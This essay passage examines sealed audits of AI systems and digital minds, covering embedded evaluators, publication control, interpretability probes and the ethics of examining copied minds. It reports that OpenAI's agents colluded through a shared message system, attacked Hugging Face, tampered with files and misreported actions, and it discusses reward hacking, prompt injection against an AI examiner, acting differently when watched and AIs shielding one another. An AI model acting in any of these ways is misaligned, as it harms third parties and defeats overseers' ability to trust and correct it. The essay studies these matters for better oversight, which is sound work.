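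The researchers ran this with 110 questions and passages from 725 research papers. Agents that could read before buying produced better answers than agents that saw only titles and similar details, but they could also make poor purchases. The researchers tested whether models would pay for two rewordings of the same passage, or choose the more expensive one for no reason, and found that telling them to simulate a debate between a keen buyer and a thrifty one often led to better choices. The experiment shows that such an examiner can be useful, but because the researchers ran the whole market themselves, it doesn't show whether a hostile buyer could recover the deleted text.

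*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) argues that reading a secret once may not be enough to judge it. In one of its examples, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One fact would raise the estimate to 40%, but a second would bring it back down to 20%. If the buyer scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the first fact alone seems to improve the forecast by 0.31, and the two together by only 0.04. A seller paid for the apparent improvement will hide the second fact, although knowing only the first leaves the buyer about 0.05 worse off than knowing neither.

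Under the Recursive Inspection Protocol, the examiner can read offers of context from anyone who has some before it buys the first fact. It can then read offers of information that would help it judge that context, and so on down to a fixed depth. It decides what to buy from the deepest level upwards and remembers everything it has bought. In a simpler version that forgets more, an agent might use the fact that boiling removes the toxins in legumes to decide which warnings to buy, forget that fact, and then eat rice when boiled legumes would have been healthier.

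The paper proves that a rational agent that doesn't yet know what it will be offered would prefer this protocol to any other that follows the same rules about paying for information. It also presents a working server. But somebody has to know the missing context and offer it, and when the evidence is a company's private files, the company may be the only one that knows it.

### What the parties still have to trust

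*Structured Transparency Continued*, from the privacy software group OpenMined, treats these schemes as one kind of engineering problem. *Structured transparency* means arranging a flow of information so that each party learns only what everyone has agreed it should. It has five parts: hiding the inputs, limiting what the outputs reveal, checking that the inputs are genuine, checking that the outputs have the right properties, and controlling who can change the arrangement. Secure hardware mainly helps with hiding the inputs.

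The usual hardware for a forgetful examiner is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip also produces an *attestation*, a signed record of which program is running. Both sides could inspect the examiner's program in advance, and the subject would hand over its files only after checking the attestation. In *NDAI Agreements* (2025), Stephenson, Miller and colleagues modelled an inventor and an investor who negotiate through AI agents inside such hardware. They found that the inventor could safely reveal an invention worth less than the hardware could protect.

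In October 2025, researchers attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted keys that let them forge attestations for protected environments on Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access, so the parties have to care who keeps the machine, as they do with a warhead detector.

The examiner's judgement is harder to inspect than its program. Someone who knows that a language model will read a file can plant text in it to influence the model's decision, and once the operator wipes the examiner, nobody can check what affected that decision. Wiping also destroys the record that an appeal would need. However, the same program can take thousands of blind tests before it reads a real file, which is a big advantage over a human examiner, provided the program can't distinguish the tests from real cases.

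A question that is harmless when asked once can reveal a secret when asked repeatedly. If a company's lowest acceptable price is a whole number of dollars between zero and a million, someone who may ask "is it below this figure?" can find it in 20 questions. The parties therefore need to limit both the number of questions and their wording, and prevent either side from changing those limits alone. OpenMined describes cryptographic schemes in which every party, or an agreed majority, must consent to a change.

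Authenticity is probably the hardest part. A cryptographic signature can show who sent a file and that nobody has altered it since, but the sender may have signed something false. OpenMined imagines a researcher choosing among 635 owners of breast cancer data that nobody may look at. The researcher could start with the 40 that are well-known hospitals, then judge the others by whether models trained on their data work. Judging them this way takes time and requires some outside data for comparison. An AI examiner could instead check with original sources, as auditors do when they write to a company's bank, but each source that answered would learn that an examination was taking place.

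## How do outside audits of AI systems handle sealed evidence today?

Outside audits of AI companies mostly rely on contracts instead of special hardware. An evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement, examines a model, its logs or the company's internal records, and publishes a report after the company removes some details. The public learns more than a pass or fail but less than the evaluator knows. The agreement protects the company's trade secrets but not the model, which has no say in who reads its reasoning or what they quote from it.

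### Evaluators inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside an AI company with about the same access as an employee. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its first, Faculty, a firm owned by the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, talk directly to employees, check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

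Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. This creates the same conflict of interest as in a financial audit, but without the rules that bind financial auditors. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI. Anthropic considers this experience an advantage, but it may also make Accenture reluctant to antagonize a leading AI company.

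The same day, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, the AI Evaluator Forum, published an open letter about embedded evaluation. More than 100 experts signed it, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists the conditions they set:

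- Evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors.
- They should be able to speak to the board.
- They should be free to publish their results, and the company shouldn't be able to retaliate.
- Each company should admit several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

Access to the board matters because an evaluator who finds a problem might otherwise have to raise it with the managers who caused it. Using several evaluators would make it harder for a company to rely on one lenient firm, provided all of them can publish. The coalition's members would probably do some of this work themselves, so they stand to gain from these conditions.

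### Who decides what to publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) quotes two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

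The companies fear that an evaluator who has worked inside one of them could take its secrets to a competitor. Safeguards under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time.

Both safeguards could weaken an audit. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy from the company too, because without it outsiders can't fully trust the evaluators' independence or results. An employee who watches an evaluator design a test also learns what the test will look for, which could give the company the kind of advantage KPMG got from a stolen inspection list. An evaluator who sees only one company also has less to compare it with.

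*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say so when the cuts are large.

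A company whose approval is required for a report can block a conclusion it dislikes, while one that can only remove details leaves the conclusion in place but may deprive readers of the evidence for it. Another person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information about a model's risks can overlap with what a company considers crucial intellectual property. If a company found a cheaper way to train models that also made them more deceptive, an evaluator couldn't fully explain the danger without describing the method.

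OpenAI's written policy leaves this problem unresolved. In it, the company promises evaluators editorial autonomy but also recognises a need to protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). If a report notes that the company made large cuts, readers at least know that something is missing, as they do after a lawyer's noisy withdrawal. It would help more if a neutral party settled disputes about what is secret, as European courts and data protection authorities already do when a credit bureau refuses to explain a score.

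### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has worked under several versions of these terms. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the public report. METR noted that no other report on its website had required such approval.

In 2026 METR investigated a much more serious case. That July, OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises to test AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged messages through a shared software system. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

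Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI sometimes provided it.

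At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the break-in. That sample probably overrepresented the agents that took part in the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set that covered nearly every agent that had used the main message board.

OpenAI and METR agreed in advance on seven questions, covering which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid anything, how they worked together, and whether the exercise itself had contributed. The investigators couldn't look into whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour, and they couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix the problem. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's models would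 probably want those answers most.

METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some information about how it had trained and used the main model involved. That information may be a trade secret, but it could also help explain why the model behaved as it did. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

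The table shows how much of the result readers have to take on trust.

| Claim | What METR could check | What readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts cover nearly all the agents that used the message board | It tried to trace 100 random messages to the transcripts, and estimated that the agents covered had produced well over 95% of the activity | OpenAI, which supplied both the messages and the transcripts |
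| OpenAI removed nothing from the transcripts | It noticed no sign of cuts | OpenAI's assurance |
| The attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July | The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account agree | Very little |
| The public report omits nothing important without a note | It knew what OpenAI had cut | METR's assurance |
| OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use the main model either | Nothing | OpenAI's assurance |

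The agents being audited had also tampered with their own files, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions they had deliberately misreported. The examples METR found were small, obvious experiments that the agents seem to have meant for an automated scorer rather than human investigators. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed subtler ones.

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were as long as a shelf of books. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and tried to check its work by hand. But about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that its descriptions often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. METR didn't catch the model lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed. Readers discussing *Brief independent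 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong asked whether METR could have used another company's model, which seems an obvious precaution.

METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. It still had a reason to be tactful, because it depends on companies for access. METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions while drafting the report and negotiating the cuts, but it stands by its main conclusions. Few certifiers are so open about this kind of pressure, which a ban on fees wouldn't remove.

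The report seems to have some claim to independence, though one LessWrong reader argued that nobody should call it independent. The investigation produced findings that a company might have preferred not to publish, and it improved on the first explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke in to steal the answers to the exercises. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the exercises were scored, because many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis.

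### Proposals for stricter audits

OpenAI chose to invite METR. The attack didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more demanding system for companies that develop the most advanced AI. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which are meant to show readers how far an audit relies on the company's word:

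- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and can mainly judge one particular system.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more internal information and covers the company as a whole, including its security and how its managers make decisions about safety. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** aren't feasible yet. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

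METR's investigation is hard to place on this scale because METR saw a great deal of internal material but studied a single incident and depended on OpenAI for nearly all its data. A label describing these limits would still be more informative than the word "independent", which companies can apply to almost any outside review.

Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and a body like the PCAOB to supervise auditors.

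The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator would see the full version. Someone other than the auditor could then notice if the public version left out a serious risk. But a board has its own reasons to keep quiet, so this protection is much stronger when a regulator also reads the full report.

Findings would also expire automatically when the facts behind them changed. A pilot's medical certificate can last for months because most people's health changes slowly, but a company can alter an AI system within days of an audit. Anyone relying on the audit would therefore need to know which version the auditor examined.

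In the US, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would put oversight of advanced AI in a federal framework led by civilians. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

The Trump administration has its own framework for voluntary government reviews of AI models but told companies it wouldn't publish the document, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but when the whole framework is sealed, a bank that hears a model passed a government review can't tell what passing required, and a company that hasn't seen the rules may be reluctant to volunteer.

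A company can also turn down a voluntary examination. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). People can judge this refusal because it became public, but they might not hear about the next one.

### How far do auditors read a model's internal states?

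METR read the agents' *chains of thought*, which are notes that a model writes for itself while it works on a task. These notes can be very revealing, and many of the agents openly discussed cheating in them. But they may also leave out or misrepresent what is driving the model's behaviour. Checking that would mean studying the calculations inside the model, which METR couldn't do for the main model in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

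A language model processes text through *layers*, each turning one long list of numbers into another. An auditor with access to these layers can look for patterns in the numbers, such as those that tend to appear when the model is lying, even if its answer looks honest. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small program that learns these patterns from examples labelled honest or dishonest. It produces a score but doesn't translate the numbers into readable thoughts.

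In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers. If that system gave high marks to recipes containing chocolate, for example, the model would add chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not.

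This blind test of the auditors had a known right answer, and it suggests that deep access helps. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, so their success doesn't show that the internals alone would have been enough. The researchers had also planted the objective, and one that arose by accident might be harder to recognise.

Goyal and colleagues tested the value of access more systematically in November 2026. They varied how much of a model the auditor could see, how many questions the auditor could ask it, and the size of the auditor's probe, which stood for computing power. They looked for different combinations that produced equally good audits. If extra questions can make up for less access, a company can keep more of its model sealed without making the audit worse.

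Asking more questions worked best when the auditor was measuring discrimination, defined as the difference between a program's average predictions for two groups of people. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so going from 4 questions to 100, the range in the study, should cut that error to about a fifth. Seeing inside the program helped the auditor less.

Access was decisive when the auditor had to detect a dishonest company. In this task, the company sometimes reported its model's answer to a different question than the auditor had asked, and looking at the model's internal layers helped the auditor most. A company that wants to keep its model sealed can reasonably offer more computing power and more questions instead of access for a discrimination audit, but these are a poor substitute when the auditor doubts the company's honesty.

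For the third task, the researchers tried to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one hidden layer made detection much better, but access to more layers added little. As with the polygraph, if a model rarely lies, most of the answers a probe flags may be honest.

These experiments were easier than a real audit in some ways. The first two tasks used small programs that the researchers had built, and the probes in all three tasks learned from examples with known answers. An auditor facing a new model may have no reliable examples of its lies. Goyal and colleagues also cite research showing that existing lie detectors consistently miss some kinds of lie, especially when nothing in the conversation reveals the lie.

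They therefore tested their probes on kinds of lies the probes hadn't been trained on. Access to more of the model didn't always help detect these lies, though using larger probes did. Even with full access to a company's model, an auditor might miss a new kind of deception.

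## Which of these lessons apply to minds that can be read and copied?

Suppose the science improves until an examiner with full access can usually tell whether a digital mind means harm. If we apply the record of pilots, auditors and spies to that examiner, we are arguing by analogy. The arithmetic of errors applies to any subject. But lessons about why people lie, take bribes or misuse files apply only if digital minds and their examiners are enough like people, which is a guess. Most proposals for auditing such minds come from writers imagining future societies rather than from experiments.

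### Reading the subject instead of asking it

A pilot can hide depression by leaving it off a form, but an examiner wouldn't have to rely on what a digital mind reports, and could also test copies of it. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) suggests using exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software to find out where the loyalties of an emulation, a software model that mimics a human brain, lie. A human official who gets a fake bribe offer every week soon realizes it's a test, but a fresh copy of a mind remembers none of the earlier offers, so the examiner could make the offer 10,000 times and change one detail each time.

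A copied mind may still suspect that it is being tested. In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by emulations, Hanson (2016) expects them to agree to spend time in simulations that they can't tell from reality, so an emulation in an odd situation would suspect a simulation and be especially loyal. This suspicion would help deter crime, but it makes audits less informative, because an examiner who watches a copy refuse a bribe may learn only how it behaves when it feels watched.

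Reading a mind's current thoughts is also different from reading its character. Mecacci and Haselager (2017), in *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading*, distinguish what a person is thinking or feeling now from lasting traits such as self-control. They also ask whether a reading is relevant to its purpose as well as accurate. An examiner might correctly find that a mind has no plan to steal, but only because it hasn't yet had an opportunity.

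Pilots sometimes avoid creating a medical record by not seeing a doctor. The closest equivalent for a digital mind may be training that, whether or not the company intends it, leaves dangerous reasoning in a form that examiners don't recognise. The pressure to train this way would be stronger the more the company's sales depend on passing the audit.

Keeping copies of a mind should make it easier to learn from a test it wrongly passed. The CIA could reread Aldrich Ames's polygraph charts after his arrest, but it couldn't examine the Ames of 1986 again. If someone had kept a copy of a mind from when it passed, a new examiner could look for what the first one missed. Hanson expects archived copies to help courts establish what an emulation knew and intended.

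### Rival examiners and temporary ones

Two doctors who examine a pilot on different days may disagree because the pilot slept badly before one of the exams. Rival certifiers could examine identical copies of a digital mind, so any disagreement would have to come from the examiners or their methods. A regulator could then spot an unusually lenient examiner without knowing which verdicts were right.

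Agreement between examiners would mean less if they were copies of each other, since they would tend to make the same mistakes. Examiners might also favour their relatives. Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a "clan", and expects favouritism within clans to be a bigger problem than family favouritism is today, big enough to make professional experts less reliable. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an AI examiner that sees surveillance, modification and shutdown as harms may have a motive to shield another AI system from them. The paper adds that nobody has established a link between that view and shielding in current models.

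The examiner could also be a temporary copy. Hanson calls a copy that exists for a single short task a "spur" and suggests using them for auditing and police work. A police spur could search private information and report only violations of the law. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) describe a similar inspector that has public source code and forgets what it saw.

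If the relying party is also a digital mind, it might not need an outside certifier at all. Hanson describes a "safe" that works roughly like this:

1. A seller with a secret and a doubtful buyer each make a copy of themselves.
2. The two copies enter a sealed computer, where the seller's copy can reveal everything.
3. The buyer's copy decides whether the buyer would agree to the deal if it knew the secret.
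4. Only a yes or a no leaves the computer.

The buyer relies on the judgement of a copy of itself, so there is no third party to bribe. But a persuasive seller might still fool or manipulate the copy, and the buyer would never find out how.

A spur has no career, so future fees can't tempt it. But it has no future income to lose by lying either, and in Strausz's model the risk of that loss keeps the certifier honest. Someone could also bribe a spur by paying its clan. The reputation at stake would therefore have to belong to the clan or to whoever supplied the examiner.

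It is also unclear whether it is acceptable to end an examiner after an hour's work. Hanson expects emulations in a harshly competitive economy to see this as choosing not to remember part of their life, but that doesn't show they would be right. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that deleting a copy with a human-like mind plausibly destroys a person. They think a person might survive losing some memories, so restoring the examiner to its state before the audit may be less objectionable. Shulman proposes restoring teams that monitor treaties between rival powers in this way, so that neither side can use what the monitors saw to plan an attack.

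### What would a thief get?

A thief who broke into an organization that examines digital minds might steal copies of the minds themselves, whereas the hacker who broke into Vastaamo stole notes about patients. Bostrom and Shulman compare such a theft to kidnapping and human trafficking, because the thief could make the stolen copies work or mistreat them.

The theft of one mind from an examiner could also endanger copies the examiner never held. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone with exact copies of a mind could experiment on them to find psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack, and then use it on every other copy. Changing a password wouldn't help, because the weakness is part of the mind.

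Using several rival examiners therefore makes a leak more likely. If each examiner has a 1% chance of losing its copy of the mind, sending copies to five of them raises the chance of a leak to about 4.9%. Bringing the examiners to one well-guarded machine would be safer, but it would give whoever runs the machine more power.

### Tying the verdict to one version

A company could pass an audit with one mind and then sell a modified version under the same name. A *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the mind's whole file, would reveal the switch because changing any part of the file changes the code. This check is more reliable than any available to certifiers of people.

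But a mind that learns from its work would stop matching its fingerprint within hours. One solution is to restart it regularly from the certified version. Shulman suggests ending copies after a limited time so that their values can't drift, though this discards whatever they have learned. Another is to allow some learning and repeat the audit often. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved versions of a mind could observe how later changes affect it and approve or veto those changes. An earlier version knows what it used to value, which an outside examiner might miss, but if the first audit was wrong, the version with the veto is untrustworthy too.

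A company could also keep altering a mind until some version passed. If each untrustworthy version has a 1% chance of passing, and the chances are independent, a company that submits 100 such versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one pass. The company could do this with a single certifier, whereas subjects who shop for a verdict today need a choice of certifiers.

### A million minds from twenty originals

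Suppose there are 1,000,000 digital minds, 100 of them dangerous, and an audit classifies both safe and dangerous minds correctly 99% of the time. It would flag 99 of the dangerous minds and 9,999 of the safe ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged minds would be dangerous, for the same reason that most people who fail a screening polygraph are innocent. A pass is more useful because it lowers the chance that a mind is dangerous from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 990,000.

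This treats the million minds as unrelated. Now suppose they are exact copies of 20 originals, with 50,000 copies of each. If one copy is dangerous, all 50,000 are. To keep the same average, suppose each original has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. The examiners test each original once and apply the verdict to all its copies.

| | Unrelated minds | 20 lines of identical copies |
|---|---|---|
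| Dangerous minds | 100 | Usually none, but a 1 in 500 chance of 50,000 or more |
| Safe minds flagged, on average | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Chance of flagging no safe minds | Practically zero | About 82% |
| Dangerous minds passed, on average | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of one wrong verdict | One mind | 50,000 minds |

The averages don't change, but the errors now come in blocks. Most audits make no errors. In about 18% of audits, the examiners wrongly fail at least one line, and 50,000 or more safe minds lose their jobs at once. In about one audit in 50,000, they pass a dangerous line, and 50,000 dangerous minds go to work with a certificate. One disaster of that size may be much harder for society to survive than 50,000 separate failures spread over many years.

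Testing every copy separately wouldn't help much, because an examiner that misreads one copy will probably misread the others in the same way. A good track record can also mislead. If a million minds are copies of about 20 originals, and all of them pass and go a year without trouble, that is closer to 20 independent successes than to a million.

Having only 20 originals does make careful work practical. If examiners put the effort of auditing a million minds once into the originals instead, they could spend 50,000 times as long on each. A successful appeal by one copy could also clear the whole line.

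Real copies would start to differ as soon as they had different experiences, so they would fall somewhere between the two columns. An inherited quirk that confuses the examiner would still affect every copy, but a grudge that one copy developed at work might affect only that copy.

### A sealed audit, step by step

Suppose a bank wants to let a digital mind run its payments. One possible audit, assembled from the better parts of the human institutions, would go like this:

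1. **Fix the question.** The bank, the mind and the company that built it agree on something narrow, such as "Would this mind divert the bank's money or help anyone else to do so?" They publish the question, so everyone knows what a pass means.
2. **Identify the version.** The company loads the mind onto a guarded machine, and the certifier publishes its fingerprint.
3. **Draw the examiners at random.** A public body picks three from a pool of rival suppliers, excluding any that share an origin with the mind. A central fund pays them the same fee whatever they decide, as in Gujarat.
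4. **Examine the mind.** Each examiner works alone on its own copy, inside the machine. Some of the minds they see are tests with flaws that someone has planted.
5. **Release the verdict.** If at least two of the three agree, the certifier announces a pass or a fail, along with the fingerprint, the question and an expiry date. It also lists failed and abandoned audits, to discourage shopping.
6. **Keep a record and allow an appeal.** The examiners write down their reasons and encrypt them, and no single party has the whole key. The mind gets a summary and can ask for new examiners and an independent advocate.
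7. **Delete the evidence.** The certifier erases the working copies and restores the examiners to their earlier state. It deletes the record after the appeal deadline, unless an inquiry has begun. The company keeps one encrypted copy of the audited version, and loses the certificate if it destroys that copy early.

If three examiners are each right 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be wrong about a given mind only 0.03% of the time. Among a million unrelated minds, a majority of the three would flag about 300 safe ones, compared with 9,999 for a single examiner. But if all three make a tenth of their mistakes together, the number rises to about 1,240. Finding examiners that make different mistakes is therefore more useful than adding more of the same kind.

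The mind's builder can't choose the examiners or pay for a favourable verdict, but it might still capture the process by influencing who gets into the pool. If only a few companies can build good examiners, those companies may be the ones whose minds need auditing. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with machines that enforce treaties. They suggest that the less expert side design the machine and the more expert side inspect it, which makes it harder to hide a trick. Here, the bank's side would build the examiner and the AI company would check it. This fails if the bank's side can't build a good enough examiner.

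**Leakage.** Only the verdict leaves the machine during the audit. Shulman would keep monitors' messages short and public so that they can't contain codes, and a pass-or-fail verdict has almost no room for one. The main risk is the company's encrypted copy, but the company already has the mind, so the audit adds little to that risk. A summary for an appeal could reveal more than the verdict, especially if it quotes the mind's thoughts.

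The audit is weakest against abuse. A government that controlled the machine could replace the question about payments with one about political loyalty, and the other steps would work just as well. Accurate mind-reading would have made it easier for investigators to remove gay employees in the 1950s. Shulman warns that copies with fixed loyalties could police every resident closely enough to protect a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. The law would have to limit which questions anyone may ask, and courts would have to enforce those limits against the government.

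### Can a digital mind consent?

The law hasn't settled how strongly to protect mental privacy, even for people. *Formalizing Mental Privacy in LogiKEy* (Pasetto, Benzmüller and Markovich, 2026) describes two views. On one, mental privacy is part of the ordinary right to privacy, which other interests can sometimes outweigh. On the other, it is part of freedom of thought, which lawyers often describe as absolute, although it may protect only certain kinds of belief. If the law extended these views to digital minds, the first might allow a compulsory audit with good safeguards, while the second might forbid it.

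Pasetto and colleagues also show how reading a mind can lead to controlling it. In their example, a platform is forbidden to force a user, Alice, to believe that climate change is acceptable. It reads her beliefs and finds that she would reach that conclusion if she thought last year was too cold, so it steers her into thinking so. Alice then draws the conclusion herself, and a check for direct coercion would not detect the manipulation. An examiner that remembered how its subjects reason could do the same to them.

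*Minding Rights*, a paper on human neurotechnology, points out that the technology could let others check, and even override, what people report about their own mental states. Similarly, a digital mind that failed an audit might sincerely deny having the intention the examiner found, and the bank would probably believe the examiner.

Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. They add that consent isn't enough, because a company could design a mind to agree to anything. But they also think society may need to monitor private computers, and even private thoughts, since a digital mind could create other minds inside itself and abuse them. This would justify some inspections without the subject's consent.

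Bradley and Saad are more troubled by surveillance. They imagine Emma, an emulation whose makers constantly watch her thoughts, deceive her in tests and change whatever they dislike. She might eventually agree to all of it, but they don't think consent counts if deception and brainwashing produced it. They want developers to delay creating minds like Emma's until these problems are solved, though they don't claim that making such minds safe ethically is impossible.

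A partial answer is to ask a version of the mind saved before anyone trained it to agree. This might work for an emulation of a particular adult, but not for Emma, whose earliest versions were too incoherent to have beliefs or wishes.

Auditors also have a practical reason to care how an audit feels to its subject. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that if AI systems have states resembling welfare, those states will affect their behaviour whether or not they matter morally. If so, an audit that distresses an AI system may give misleading results, much as some patients' blood pressure rises in a doctor's office.

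### Secure homes

The computer scientist Paul Christiano has proposed a way for digital people to keep others out of their minds. Each person would live inside a "home", a program that controls what reaches them and what leaves. Cryptographers would then obfuscate the person and the home together, scrambling the code so that it still runs but nobody can read its workings. Someone who stole the code could run it and send the person messages, but couldn't read or rewrite the person's thoughts. The person could ignore the messages and do something else.

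A thief could still save a snapshot and try a billion different messages, rewinding after each one, until the person said something useful. To address this, Christiano's second step uses a small tamper-resistant device that signs each incoming message and numbers it in order. The home will not run on a message without the right signature, so the person has only one history.

The scheme is far from practical because obfuscation currently slows a program down by a factor of around ten billion. Christiano wouldn't be surprised if the factor eventually fell to two, but thinks 10,000 is also plausible. The scheme also can't stop whoever owns the computer from deleting the person.

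A secure home would keep out honest examiners as well as thieves. The resident could invite an examiner in, but the bank would need to know that the examiner had met the real resident and not a well-behaved substitute. Because the resident has a single history, three rival examiners could not each receive a copy unless the resident had agreed to allow extra copies. Perhaps a builder could install an examiner in the home before sealing it, with permission to send out only a verdict. That would protect the resident better than any guarded machine, but the idea is speculative, and the proposal it builds on is not yet practical to run.

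### Would a refusal look like guilt?

In Lizzeri's model, buyers assume the worst about any seller without a certificate. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a digital mind might likewise assume the worst if it had no certificate, especially if audits became cheap, accurate and private, because a safe mind would then have few reasons to refuse one.

Suppose 1% of minds are dangerous and 90% of those refuse to be audited. If 10% of safe minds also refuse, because they value their privacy, a mind that refuses has about an 8% chance of being dangerous. A bank might reasonably decide not to hire it, but would usually be rejecting a safe mind. As more employers reject minds that refuse audits, more safe minds will accept audits to get work. If only 0.1% of safe minds still refuse, the chance that a refuser is dangerous rises to about 90%. Employers' suspicion of refusers, which was mostly unfair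 at first, becomes accurate because it pressures safe minds to accept audits.

For any brain-reading method, Mecacci and Haselager ask whether someone could use it on a person against their will. An audit that a mind can refuse, but needs for every job, is close to compulsory. The decision to refuse may not even be the mind's own, since a company that owns it might reject an audit to protect a trade secret. Such a refusal is little evidence of whether the mind is dangerous.

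The medical examination for pilots is a reasonable model. Someone who refuses it can't fly an airliner but can still rent a flat or open a bank account. A digital mind that refuses an audit could similarly lose the chance to run a bank's payments without losing the right to do other work. Protecting that right would probably take a law against asking for certificates where little is at stake, because every employer would have a reason to ask for one if asking had no downside.
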